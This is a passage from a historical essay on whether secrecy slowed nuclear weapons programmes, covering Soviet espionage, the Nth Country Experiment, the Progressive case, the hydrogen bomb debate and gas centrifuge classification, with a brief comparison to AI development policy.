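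Soviet scientists used the material directly. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov were under pressure to build a bomb quickly and so decided to copy the American design. Most of their colleagues did not know that the design was copied. Kurchatov became known for remarkable scientific intuition, but his apparent insights often came from intelligence reports. Some veterans of the project found this hard to accept when it came out decades later.

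Estimates of the time this saved mostly fall between one and two years:

- Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had speeded up the Soviet bomb by between one and two years, according to a newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*.
- The US Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project, as quoted in an online discussion, *What are the consequences of a longer atomic monopoly?*, puts the saving from all espionage at 12 to 18 months or more.
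- The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wrote in 1994 of about two years, "according to some estimates".
- Holloway was vaguer in 1995, when the Carnegie Corporation (1995) reported his view that stolen secrets saved "months or even years".

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because later writers may have repeated Dean's range instead of working out their own. Dean gave that range about a year after the Soviet test, when Americans knew almost nothing about the internal workings of the Soviet project.

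There are still good reasons to think espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two rather than a decade. Soviet physics had been strong since the 1920s, and Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly. In 1951 they tested a version of the Nagasaki bomb that weighed half as much and was twice as powerful, according to the history blog Weapons and Warfare, which they could hardly have done if they were only able to copy. It is harder to argue that espionage saved almost no time, because Kurchatov wrote to a senior official that it had provided "very important guidelines for our research" and had let the project bypass some of the work.

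### Uranium and industry

After Hiroshima, Stalin turned a small laboratory programme into the country's top priority. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on "a Russian scale" and spare no expense. The project had money and a foreign design, but it still lacked uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get the ore. It had barely prospected, its deposits in Central Asia were undeveloped, and the mine it knew of in Czechoslovakia would not yield much.

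Groves also tried to slow the Soviet bomb project by restricting uranium rather than information. American troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to come under Soviet control, and in December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. The attempt eventually failed because uranium was far less rare than he believed. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany, and most of the early Soviet project's uranium came from Eastern Europe.

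The uranium shortage still delayed the Soviet project. In 1945 Khariton and another physicist found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. According to Khariton, Kurchatov reckoned that this find saved them a year in building their first experimental reactor. Some estimates put the time saved by all the spying at no more than a year. A year saved on the reactor may not have been a year saved on the bomb, but the comparison gives an idea of how much ore mattered.

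More than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet atomic project in some way in 1951, according to official figures cited by Holloway. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, and over 100,000 more mined or prospected for it inside the Soviet Union. About 200,000 worked in construction. The weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium works together employed about 100,000.

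Kurchatov had first promised that a bomb would be ready in 1947. Beria had to tell Stalin that the project would miss that date, and the target slipped again, to August 1949. Problems shut down the first plutonium production reactor for a year. Enrichment went worse, and the project had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

Full-scale work in the United States began in late 1942, and the first test came less than three years later, in July 1945. The Soviet crash programme started in August 1945 with a description of a working bomb and took four years to reach a test. The comparison is partly unfair because the war had wrecked the western Soviet Union, but it still makes it hard to believe that the Soviet project mainly lacked design knowledge. A finished design is useless until there is plutonium for the bomb. If Soviet physicists could have designed their own bomb by the time the plutonium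 was ready, the stolen design did not bring the test forward, and any time saved came from reports about reactors and plutonium.

Many Americans nonetheless took the speed of the Soviet success as a sign of theft, but American expectations were a poor basis for judging that speed. According to a CIA history, analysts estimated in October 1946, with very little evidence, that the Soviet Union would probably produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts other predictions ranging from two years to twenty to never. The 1949 test came before the analysts' range but two years later than Kurchatov had expected.

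The Soviet project depended on foreign work even more clearly than Germany's did in 1939, because the first Soviet bomb copied an American design. But the project got most of what it took from spies, so keeping the design out of print did little to slow it. Withholding industrial details may have done more. Smyth listed the barriers used to enrich uranium at Oak Ridge among the major secrets left out of his report, and the Soviet project struggled longest with enrichment. Given the state of Soviet industry, it would probably have struggled with enrichment anyway, and nothing in the record shows how much of the difficulty was due to secrecy.

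### Three physicists and a library

By the early 1960s American officials worried less about the Soviet Union than about which countries would build the bomb next. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and analysts called the prospect of further spread the "Nth country problem". In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to learn how much an Nth country could do from public sources. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains the release of government records, has published the documents that survive in readable form. The laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible nuclear weapon" from open literature. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and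 Pipkorn left the following year. The experiment was planned for one year but lasted three, ending in April 1967, with the physicists working on it only part-time.

The laboratory tried hard to keep its own knowledge from the three. They had to avoid classified material, and they could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, in case an expert's reaction gave something away. They could use the laboratory's computers for calculations. They needed security clearances because, under the Atomic Energy Act, any useful idea they had would be classified as soon as they had it.

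A 1967 State Department notice said that three young physicists, working part-time, had "succeeded in achieving a workable nuclear weapons design". James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the final report, later told Dobson that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

In *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment* (2012), Wellerstein was not convinced that the experiment had succeeded. He pointed out that censors had removed every passage that would show whether the design worked. In the remaining text, two Livermore experts wrote that the physicists' confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein suspected an explosion of a few kilotons at most, though he called this a hunch. Records released since then slightly favour the official view, because they show that the government described the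 experiment as a success to its own staff as well as to the participants. But a notice inviting diplomats to a briefing is not a technical assessment, and the passages that would settle the question are still secret.

Even with a perfect design, most of the work of making a bomb would have remained. Nobody in the experiment had to obtain plutonium, machine it or assemble anything. One appendix identified plutonium production as the major expense and estimated that a plant would cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Frank also suggested that not just any three physicists could have done the design work, and he placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics.

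The experiment is evidence that a design secret loses value as neighbouring fields publish, but it cannot show that secrecy was useless in 1945. Dobson and his colleagues knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could draw on two decades of published work on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. Physicists without those advantages might have needed much longer. If talented beginners could get as far as they did by 1967, later governments that wanted a bomb and failed to build one probably did not fail for lack of a design. At the end of the 1970s the number of nuclear powers was still well below Kennedy's 15, partly because of scarce material, treaties and alliances, and partly because many governments decided they did not want a bomb.

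### The magazine that wanted to explain the hydrogen bomb

The born-secret rule reached a court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article on the principle behind the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin. He had no access to secrets and had pieced it together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons factories. He wanted to show that secrecy about weapons mainly kept citizens out of the debate.

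The Department of Energy saw the article before publication, and in March the government asked a federal court to block its release. The government's lawyers argued that the article contained restricted data, whatever Morland's sources were. Even if each piece was public, they said, nobody had put the pieces together in print, and doing so would help other countries build the weapon sooner. The magazine answered that the government could not make a secret out of what a reporter had worked out from open sources.

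Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction because he worried that the article might let a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He did so even though he did not think the article was a set of instructions and accepted that building the bomb took great industrial resources. The closed states of the day, the Soviet Union and China, were irrelevant to this concern because they already had hydrogen bombs.

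His reasoning fits the evidence about fission bombs fairly well, but the article might have helped very few countries. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so a government would first have to solve the problems of ore, reactors and plutonium that had held up the Soviet Union. It would also need to run tests. Dobson and Selden, who believed their fission design needed no test, had written that they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing".

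The injunction lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher for the defence found that the government had mistakenly declassified reports on hydrogen weapons and left them on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then set out much the same ideas in a letter to a senator. On 16 September a small newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter. The government dropped its suit the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

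The government had stopped one author from publishing but could not stop others from drawing the same conclusions from the same open sources. Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own deductions secret. *Restricted Data* calls this one attempt to block publication by law inconclusive.

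## The hydrogen bomb and the dispute between Oppenheimer and Teller

The bomb that Morland wrote about gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, while the bombs of 1945 relied on fission alone. Its fuel is a form of hydrogen that needs the heat of a fission explosion to ignite, but adding more fuel makes a bigger explosion, with no obvious upper limit. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the American decision to build the weapon, puts the fuel's cost at cents per gram, compared with hundreds of dollars for the material in a fission bomb. Physicists called the idea "the Super" and expected it to be about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

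In 1949, the American government was deciding whether to build the Super, not whether to allow papers about it, because the subject was already secret. The Soviet Union, a closed state, might have been building one too. People still argue over the decision, partly because both sides of the debate wrote down their reasons and Russian archives later showed what the Soviets had been doing.

### The committee's advice

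Several American scientists and officials, Teller foremost among them, responded to the Soviet atomic test of August 1949 by proposing a crash programme for the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war. All the members except Seaborg, who was in Europe, met on 29 and 30 October.

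The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that none of its members would endorse a high-priority effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. They gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing one within five years, but objected that nobody could use such a weapon without killing civilians on a vast scale. They still wanted more fissionable material, more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continued work on boosting, in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient.

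They disagreed about whether the Soviet response should matter. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the Super. They thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union could make one within a decade. They also thought that an American programme would not deter it from trying, and that if it ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a Super.

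Fermi and Rabi, who had disagreed about secrecy in 1939, now wrote a joint statement. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States would very probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. According to Galison and Bernstein, Fermi reluctantly concluded that the United States would have to build the Super if the Soviet Union did.

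Unlike the majority's proposal, Fermi and Rabi's therefore depended on what Moscow did. The six in the majority accepted that a closed state might go ahead in secret and argued that the United States could live with the result. Oppenheimer gave a further reason in 1954, at the hearing that ended his access to government secrets. He said the committee had thought that the Soviets would be less likely to attempt the Super, and less likely to succeed, if the United States decided not to build it. The claim that they would be less likely to succeed contradicts Independence, because it assumes that the Soviet programme would benefit from the American one.

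The committee also asked the government to declassify enough about the Super to explain publicly what the weapon would do and why the United States did not want to develop it. Its members saw no need to reveal how designers hoped to ignite it.

### Teller's reply

Four years earlier, in October 1945, Teller had written to Fermi that if the hydrogen bomb was possible, they could not prevent it, and that "all that we can do is to retard its completion by some years." He also thought international control would be more stable if people knew the full extent of the danger. The letter is less fatalistic than it sounds, because many supporters of restraint hope only for a delay of some years.

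Teller's distrust of the Soviet government was partly personal. Gorelik (2020), in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, traces it to the 1938 arrest of the physicist Lev Landau, whom Teller had known as an ardent Communist. After Hiroshima, most physicists hurried back to the universities. Teller tried to keep them working on weapons and complained of their "honeymoon with mesons", according to *Memoirs* in the London Review of Books.

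In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York summarises what Teller and his allies were arguing by the autumn of 1949. York was a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, though he came to side with Oppenheimer. Teller and his allies held that the Soviet Union would eventually build a hydrogen bomb. If the United States gave up on building its own, it would at best be choosing to become a second-class power and at worst surrendering. They saw no moral difference between the hydrogen bomb and any other weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also thought the country's position would be intolerable if only the enemy had the hydrogen bomb.

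Few of the people involved had always held these views, though Teller was the most consistent. Galison and Bernstein show that Oppenheimer and Fermi both supported the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945, and backed work on it again from 1947 until the autumn of 1949.

The Atomic Energy Commission usually decided which weapons to develop after consulting the Defense Department. But the commissioners reported that they could not finally resolve whether to develop the hydrogen bomb (report reproduced in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, 1949). On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that work on the bomb would go ahead.

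### The Soviet programme

The Americans had this argument without any information about Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, they had none until the first Soviet test involving fusion, in August 1953. Much of what historians now know about that work comes from Soviet documents that became available in the 1990s. The table compares the two programmes. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, and a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons.

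| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Los Alamos holds a secret conference on the Super, which Fuchs attends | Yakov Zeldovich's group begins work on a version of the Super, the "tube" |
| 1948 | | Fuchs sends a detailed report (April); a second group, including Andrei Sakharov, joins the work (June); Sakharov proposes a different design, the "layer cake" |
| 1949 | The committee advises against the Super (October) | First atomic bomb (August) |
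| 1950 | Truman orders the work to proceed; calculations show that the Super will not work | |
| 1951 | Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam find a design that will work | |
| 1952 | "Mike" test, 10 megatons (November) | |
| 1953 | | Layer cake test, a few hundred kilotons (August); designers see that the tube will not work |
| 1954 | "Bravo" test, 15 megatons (March) | Designers find the principle that Teller and Ulam had found |
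| 1955 | | First two-stage test (November) |

Teller was right that the Soviet government would not wait for the United States. *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing* records that the second group, under Igor Tamm, received its assignment in June 1948, 16 months before Oppenheimer's committee met. York dated the Soviet effort too late, because he thought both countries had started high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950.

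Teller was wrong about who was ahead. In August 1952 he wrote that the Soviets had quite possibly advanced much further than the Americans. The United States tested the Mike device less than three months later, while the Soviet designers were still more than a year from finding a workable principle for a hydrogen bomb.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) compares tests of corresponding designs and finds that the Soviet Union was three years behind the United States. This is a fairer measure than the gap of about ten months often given in accounts of the race, which count the layer cake as a hydrogen bomb. The layer cake was a large fission bomb with some fusion in it, and its designers could not have scaled it up indefinitely. Even the three-year figure slightly overstates the American lead, because Mike was a bulky prototype, whereas the Soviet bomb of November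 1955 was dropped from an aircraft. The United States had exploded Bravo, which engineers could readily adapt for an aircraft, 20 months before that Soviet test. Wellerstein (2014), in *Sakharov's turning point*, adds that the Soviet designers had planned for three megatons and set the bomb off at half strength to limit the fallout.

The majority on Oppenheimer's committee also misjudged the timing, since the Soviet Union needed six years, not a decade. Their defenders can reply that the majority was picturing a Soviet programme with no American one to chase. The majority was right that an American effort would not deter anyone. According to Holloway, Truman's announcement and the tests of 1952 and 1954 all made the Soviet effort more urgent.

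### What Fuchs's reports were worth

In 1952 Teller and Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, argued in secret memoranda about how much Klaus Fuchs had given away. Fuchs had confessed to spying in January 1950. Holloway writes that the confession came too late to affect Truman's first decision, but Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, say the revelation did influence his second, an order for an all-out programme six weeks after the first.

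Bethe thought the reports were worse than useless. Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946, and calculations in 1950 had shown that every important point of the 1946 programme was wrong. If the Soviets were following it, he wrote, they would have "wasted a lot of effort on a project without military significance". He considered the 1951 discovery largely accidental and saw no reason to expect Soviet physicists to repeat it soon. Teller answered that the discovery was a fairly slight change to ideas that many people at Los Alamos had known in 1946. He pointed out that physicists had discussed one of its main principles at the conference in spring 1946, with Fuchs present and Bethe absent.

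German Goncharov, a physicist at the main Soviet weapons laboratory, later studied papers in the Russian presidential archive that foreign scholars could not see. According to Holloway, Goncharov's findings partly support both Teller and Bethe. Fuchs had passed on the principle that worried Teller, although he told the FBI that he had not. But the Soviet designers did not see how to use it and kept trying to make the tube work until early 1954, roughly as Bethe had predicted. In the abstract of *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996), Goncharov concludes that espionage helped the early Soviet work but that many important ideas were independent.

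The layer cake was one of the independent ideas. Sakharov came up with it within a few months of joining the project, after deciding that the tube looked unpromising. He could not study Fuchs's reports. In March 1949 Khariton asked for permission to show Tamm the intelligence, and Beria refused because he did not want more people to see the documents. Gorelik, who openly takes Teller's side against most American physicists, speculates that Sakharov was by then better prepared than Teller to grasp the principle in Fuchs's reports, and calls the refusal good luck for humanity. As with Kurchatov's colleagues during the war, a closed state had hidden stolen information from the scientists who could have used it.

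American secrecy may have delayed the Soviet hydrogen bomb more than it had delayed the Soviet fission bomb, and it mostly hid the failure of an early design, the Super. In 1950 Ulam and two colleagues, one of them Fermi, calculated that the Super would need far too much tritium, a rare and expensive form of hydrogen, to ignite, and that even then the burning would probably die out. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found an alternative, and the United States tested it about 20 months later. Soviet designers went through the same steps about three years after the Americans. They gave up on the tube, their version of the Super, around the end of 1953, found the alternative within months, and tested it about 20 months later.

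If Ulam's calculations had appeared in a journal in 1950, the Soviet designers might have dropped the tube much sooner. Fuchs could not tell them, because he was in custody by then. The match in timing does not prove that the wasted work on the tube caused the delay. Soviet physicists were also busy with the layer cake, and nobody can say when they would have had the right idea if they had given up on the tube earlier. But scientists in a secret programme who take ideas from another country also take its mistakes, and they may not find out when those mistakes are corrected.

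### Postponing the 1952 test

Some of the scientists who had lost the argument over the Super tried in 1952 to stop the test, code-named Mike. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, urged Secretary of State Dean Acheson to postpone it so that the United States could first seek an agreement with Moscow that neither country would test a hydrogen bomb. Bush called this agreement self-policing, because each side would know at once if the other broke it. The United States went ahead on 1 November, three days before a presidential election. Bush told the hearing in 1954 that the people who had pushed the test through without trying for an agreement had "a great deal to answer for".

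His plan answered the objection that closed states work in secret better than a publication limit or a general promise not to build the bomb could, because a government that can hide a research group would struggle to hide an explosion of several megatons. American scientists had detected the first Soviet atomic test, and in 1953 a committee under Bethe worked out from the fallout that the bomb the Soviets tested that August was not a true hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer's committee had insisted that designers could not be sure a Super would work without exploding one, so a ban on tests would have left both countries with theories they could not confirm.

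Bush also feared that the Soviets would learn from the test, because debris from an explosion drifts round the world and chemists can analyse it. Hirsch and Mathews took up this suspicion in 1990, arguing that if anyone gave the hydrogen bomb to Moscow, it was the people who insisted on testing early, Teller among them. Bethe told them that the debris could have led a competent group to the key idea, and that analysing it and then designing and building a bomb would take about three years. He said the British had done this using debris the Americans had shared with them from the Soviet test of 1955. Hirsch and Mathews admitted that they did not know whether the Soviets had done the same.

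Soviet designers could not answer in public for several years. A Moscow physics journal printed the article in Russian in 1991 to prompt a response, and Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov replied in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996), after the government had lifted some restrictions. The main evidence against the suspicion comes from Goncharov's work in the archive. Holloway reports that it shows that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the Mike test.

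Goncharov spent his career in the Soviet weapons laboratory and had reason to favour his colleagues, because scientists and former intelligence officers in his country were quarrelling over who deserved the credit. But he also revealed that Fuchs had supplied more than anyone had admitted, which a man protecting his laboratory's reputation would have been tempted to leave out. The dates also support his account. If the designers had learned the secret from the debris of November 1952, they would hardly have spent another year on the tube. So the fallout probably did not help Moscow, although the British case suggests that it could have.

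### Would waiting have cost anything?

York tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed the worst about Soviet intentions, that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and built what it could. The Soviets would still have exploded the layer cake in August 1953, as they did. American scientists would have detected it, and York was sure the government would have responded with a large programme. That programme would have had better computers than the 1950 one, and results from the boosting tests. York estimated that it would have produced a multimegaton explosion between September 1955 and April 1956.

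The Soviet date is harder to guess, so York described two possible worlds without the example of Mike. In the one he considered more probable, the Soviet designers would have needed until 1957 or 1958 to test. In the worst plausible one, they would have tested when they actually did.

| | What happened | York's probable world | York's worst plausible world |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American multimegaton test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
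| First Soviet multimegaton test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| American lead | 3 years | roughly 1 to 3 years | 2 months ahead to 5 months behind |

In both worlds the first such explosion anywhere happens about three years later than it did, which is the delay Teller had conceded in his letter to Fermi. But the American lead is smaller, and in the worst case there is none.

York thought the delay would have been tolerable. Turning a successful prototype into a usable stockpile takes several years, so a few months' difference between first tests would have mattered little, and American factories had more capacity. The United States also had a large stock of fission bombs, and in November 1952 it tested a 500-kiloton one, probably more powerful than the layer cake. York also saw some chance, though much less than even, that the delay would have lasted until Eisenhower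 and Khrushchev, who took arms control more seriously than their predecessors, could agree to avoid the weapon altogether.

The Soviet documents make York's more hopeful world seem less likely. He believed that the Mike test had shown Soviet designers that a better method existed, and that its fallout might have revealed the method. He now seems to have been wrong about the fallout. Goncharov also concluded that by 1950 the Soviet Union had as many ideas for nuclear weapons as the United States. York may still have been right that Mike showed a better method existed, since knowing that somebody has succeeded helps a designer who is stuck. The truth probably lies between York's two worlds, and nearer to the worse one than he supposed. His main conclusion still holds, because he had argued that even the worst plausible world was safe enough.

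Sakharov sided with Teller. In a 1989 passage that Gorelik translates, he wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood what the new weapon could do and would never have given it up. He thought they would have seen any American pause as either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness. Either way, they would have continued their work and exploited the enemy's mistake.

Sakharov's testimony carries weight because he designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize for opposing his government. Although he was a junior researcher in 1949 and was inferring what Stalin would have thought, his testimony makes the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed look hopeless while Stalin was alive. It does little to weaken the majority's argument or York's, because both allowed for the Soviets building the bomb anyway. Sakharov claimed that Moscow would not have stopped, but not that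 it would have built the bomb sooner or gained much from building it first.

Oppenheimer's later remarks make his side harder to defend. He testified in 1954 that the 1951 design was "technically sweet", and that the committee would probably have written in a different tone if it had known of that design in 1949. Yet the moral objections in its report applied equally to a bomb that worked. If a promising design could soften those objections, the restraint of 1949 depended partly on the Super's poor prospects and might not have lasted.

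### Three thousand burned magazines

The one clear attempt to restrict publication in this episode targeted *Scientific American*, which planned to run an article by Bethe in April 1950 asking the country to reconsider Truman's decision. The Atomic Energy Commission saw the article because Bethe had sent a draft to colleagues. According to the historian Alfred McCoy, writing in *Scientific American*, the Commission sent a telegram to block the article when part of the issue had already been printed. Gerard Piel, the editor, asked what exactly was wrong with it. The officials replied that any detail could compromise national security, but they eventually settled for what Piel called "ritual deletions".

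On 20 March an agent of the Commission burned the 3,000 copies already printed and supervised the melting of the plates, according to another account in the magazine. Piel feared that somebody would leak the affair to Senator Joseph McCarthy, so he told *The New York Times* himself, and the paper ran the story on its front page on 1 April.

The deletions probably kept nothing from the Soviet Union. Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) reported Piel's statement that some of the deleted material had already appeared elsewhere, and The Press' *Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) carried the editors' statement that they had considered none of it secret. Soviet designers also had Fuchs's reports, which were far more detailed than a magazine article. The Commission may have worried less about the facts than about who was stating them, since readers could infer that a well-known fact was important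 if Bethe chose to mention it. That would fit its order that spring telling its scientists not to discuss even the unclassified technical aspects of the bomb.

The censorship did hinder public debate about the bomb in the United States. Oppenheimer's committee had asked the government to tell the public more about the bomb, but its October report was secret, and most of it stayed secret until 1974. In 1950 a citizen could not find out why the government's own advisers had opposed the Super, and the Commission was cutting an article by one of the few informed people willing to argue the case in public.

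### What the comparison can carry

The decision of 1949 is evidence about unilateral restraint in building a weapon. It is much weaker evidence about limits on publication, and doesn't show that they are useless, because both programmes were secret throughout and neither side had open papers on the design to cut off. The long Soviet detour with the tube is more relevant to publication, and it suggests that such limits can be useful.

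Limiting which weapons to build and keeping research secret are separate choices. Oppenheimer wanted to build less and disclose more, while Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb but later argued for openness as well. In 1970 Teller sat on a Pentagon task force whose members thought the government could usefully cut classified scientific information by as much as 90%.

Writers on AI have drawn opposite lessons from the hydrogen bomb. Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, an opinion article by a member of Congress, blames the United States for starting an arms race by developing hydrogen bombs over Oppenheimer's objections. The article calls for Congress to regulate AI companies and for the country to work with its adversaries as well as its allies. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher,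 compared the step from human-level AI to far more capable systems with the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb. He concluded that the United States must build those systems before China does, through a government-run project, and that its laboratories must guard their methods much more closely.

The first version is wrong about the order of events. Tamm's group was working on the Soviet bomb well before Truman decided anything, so the United States sped up the race but did not start it. Aschenbrenner has better grounds for expecting a closed rival to keep going. But that alone doesn't support his conclusion, because York accepted the same point and still thought waiting was safe.

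York's reasons were specific to the hydrogen bomb. A rival could not perfect one without a test that the whole world would notice, it would then need years to build a stockpile, and the United States could meanwhile deter it with the bombs it already had. Whether the lesson applies to AI, including to current proposals for pacing its development, depends on whether each of these conditions has a counterpart. A laboratory can train and test a powerful model without any outward sign like an explosion, and it can run many copies within days of getting the model to work. If a country that is a few months behind can still defend itself with the systems it has, the majority's argument of 1949 applies fairly well to AI. Aschenbrenner believes that such a country could not, and this belief accounts for most of his disagreement with Oppenheimer's admirers.

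## The gas centrifuge, published first and classified later

The Americans learned about the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, from the Soviets and then published what they had learned. Knowledge had passed the other way earlier, when the Soviets copied an American bomb to make their first atomic bomb.

Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it very fast. The heavier uranium-238 drifts outward and leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235, as a dairy separator parts cream from milk. One machine enriches the gas very little, so a plant links many of them in a cascade. The same kind of machine can produce both the slightly enriched uranium that most power stations need and the highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs.

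*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls producing bomb material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. In the 1950s the usual way to enrich uranium was gaseous diffusion, which took an enormous plant and a great deal of electricity. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, who wrote that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a high-school cafeteria and enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year.

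Such a plant is also hard to find. Reactors give off heat that satellites can detect and leave traces that instruments can pick up in the environment, but centrifuge plants do neither. In a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), Kemp writes that the Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957 and that American intelligence repeatedly concluded it had no centrifuges. The United States learned of the plants 34 years later, when Russia disclosed them.

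### From Georgia to Virginia

The United States at first led the world in centrifuge design, according to *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009). *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarises Kemp's account of what went wrong, from *The End of Manhattan* (2012). The Manhattan Project gave all its centrifuge work to one physicist, Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia, and in 1941 it spent nearly four times as much on centrifuges as on gaseous diffusion. Beams never got his machines to run reliably, and the project dropped them in 1944. After the war, diffusion worked well enough that few Americans saw a reason to try centrifuges again.

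The Soviet Union tried again, using German and Austrian scientists it had captured. Max Steenbeck led the centrifuge research at an institute in Georgia, where Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, ran experiments. They began with the unsuccessful American design and, with Soviet colleagues, had a very good machine by 1953. Kemp argues that their improvements used engineering that was mostly about fifty years old and that Beams could have made the same changes. But Beams did not find them, despite having money, experience and several years. An answer that looks easy afterwards can still be very useful to a competent reader who would not have thought of it.

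The Soviet government released Zippe in 1956 but did not let him take any notes or reports. "I had it in my head," he recalled in a press profile reprinted as Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. At a meeting in Amsterdam the next year, he was astonished at how far the West lagged behind his old team. By Kemp's account, the design reached three countries in 1957 through former prisoners. American intelligence interviewed one, West Germany hired two, and Dutch designers learned the basic ideas from another in a long talk at a conference. The Soviet government could hide its factories for decades, but it lost control of the design after letting the designers go home.

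In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission hired Zippe to rebuild the Soviet machine at Beams's university. The born-secret rule was still in force and the Commission considered its own centrifuge research secret, but it released Zippe's reports to the public between 1958 and 1960. Kemp says it did so because officials doubted that the Soviet design had much potential and because it was inconvenient to classify reports written by a foreigner. Until then, only a few experts had known how the machine worked, and they had no documents describing it.

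### The gentlemen's agreement

The Commission soon changed its mind. In February 1960 Union Carbide, which managed the Oak Ridge laboratory, reported that "it would not be too difficult" to build a small, secret centrifuge plant for a few weapons. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reproduces that report and others from the period.

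Classifying American work would achieve little by itself, because West Germany and the Netherlands were developing centrifuges openly to make reactor fuel. The Commission thought the German programme was the most extensive in the world. In Farley (1960), *Control of and Cooperation in Gas Centrifuge Research and Development Program*, a State Department adviser was already considering how to get the two governments to restrict the work without alarming their neighbours. A 1954 treaty forbade West Germany to have nuclear weapons, so secret uranium research would look like a breach.

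In *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, Burr (2015) follows the negotiations through declassified records. American officials visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960 and found the Germans more willing than they had expected. West Germany decided to classify new centrifuge work by October, the Dutch did the same early in 1961, and Britain had already done so. The four governments never wrote down their understanding, which became known as the "gentlemen's agreement".

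The talks leaked. A trade magazine reported in August that Washington had asked West Germany to "shroud" its centrifuge work, which infuriated the Germans. On 11 October *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* put the story on their front pages, one under the headline "Cheaper A-Bomb Process is Threat to Arms Control". Flerov had to infer that fission mattered from a gap in the journals, but in 1960 anyone who wanted a bomb could read in a newspaper that the centrifuge might be a cheap way to get one.

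John McCone, the Commission's chairman, told a congressional committee that "it isn't the Soviets we're worried about". He named Japan, Israel, Egypt and Argentina instead, though others at the hearing were more afraid of China. He thought controlling the technology might be "almost entirely impossible", since a country such as Switzerland could develop it if it chose, but considered it "worth trying". One of his colleagues explained that the aim was to classify further developments, because the German results were already public.

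Wellerstein concludes that the new rules mostly restricted Americans, while scientists in Europe could work more freely. Burr's records suggest that this is too harsh, since the Germans and the Dutch imposed restrictions on themselves within a year. Kemp adds that every Western programme the Americans approached complied. The 1960 policy was weak because Zippe's reports were already in circulation by then, and nobody could recall them.

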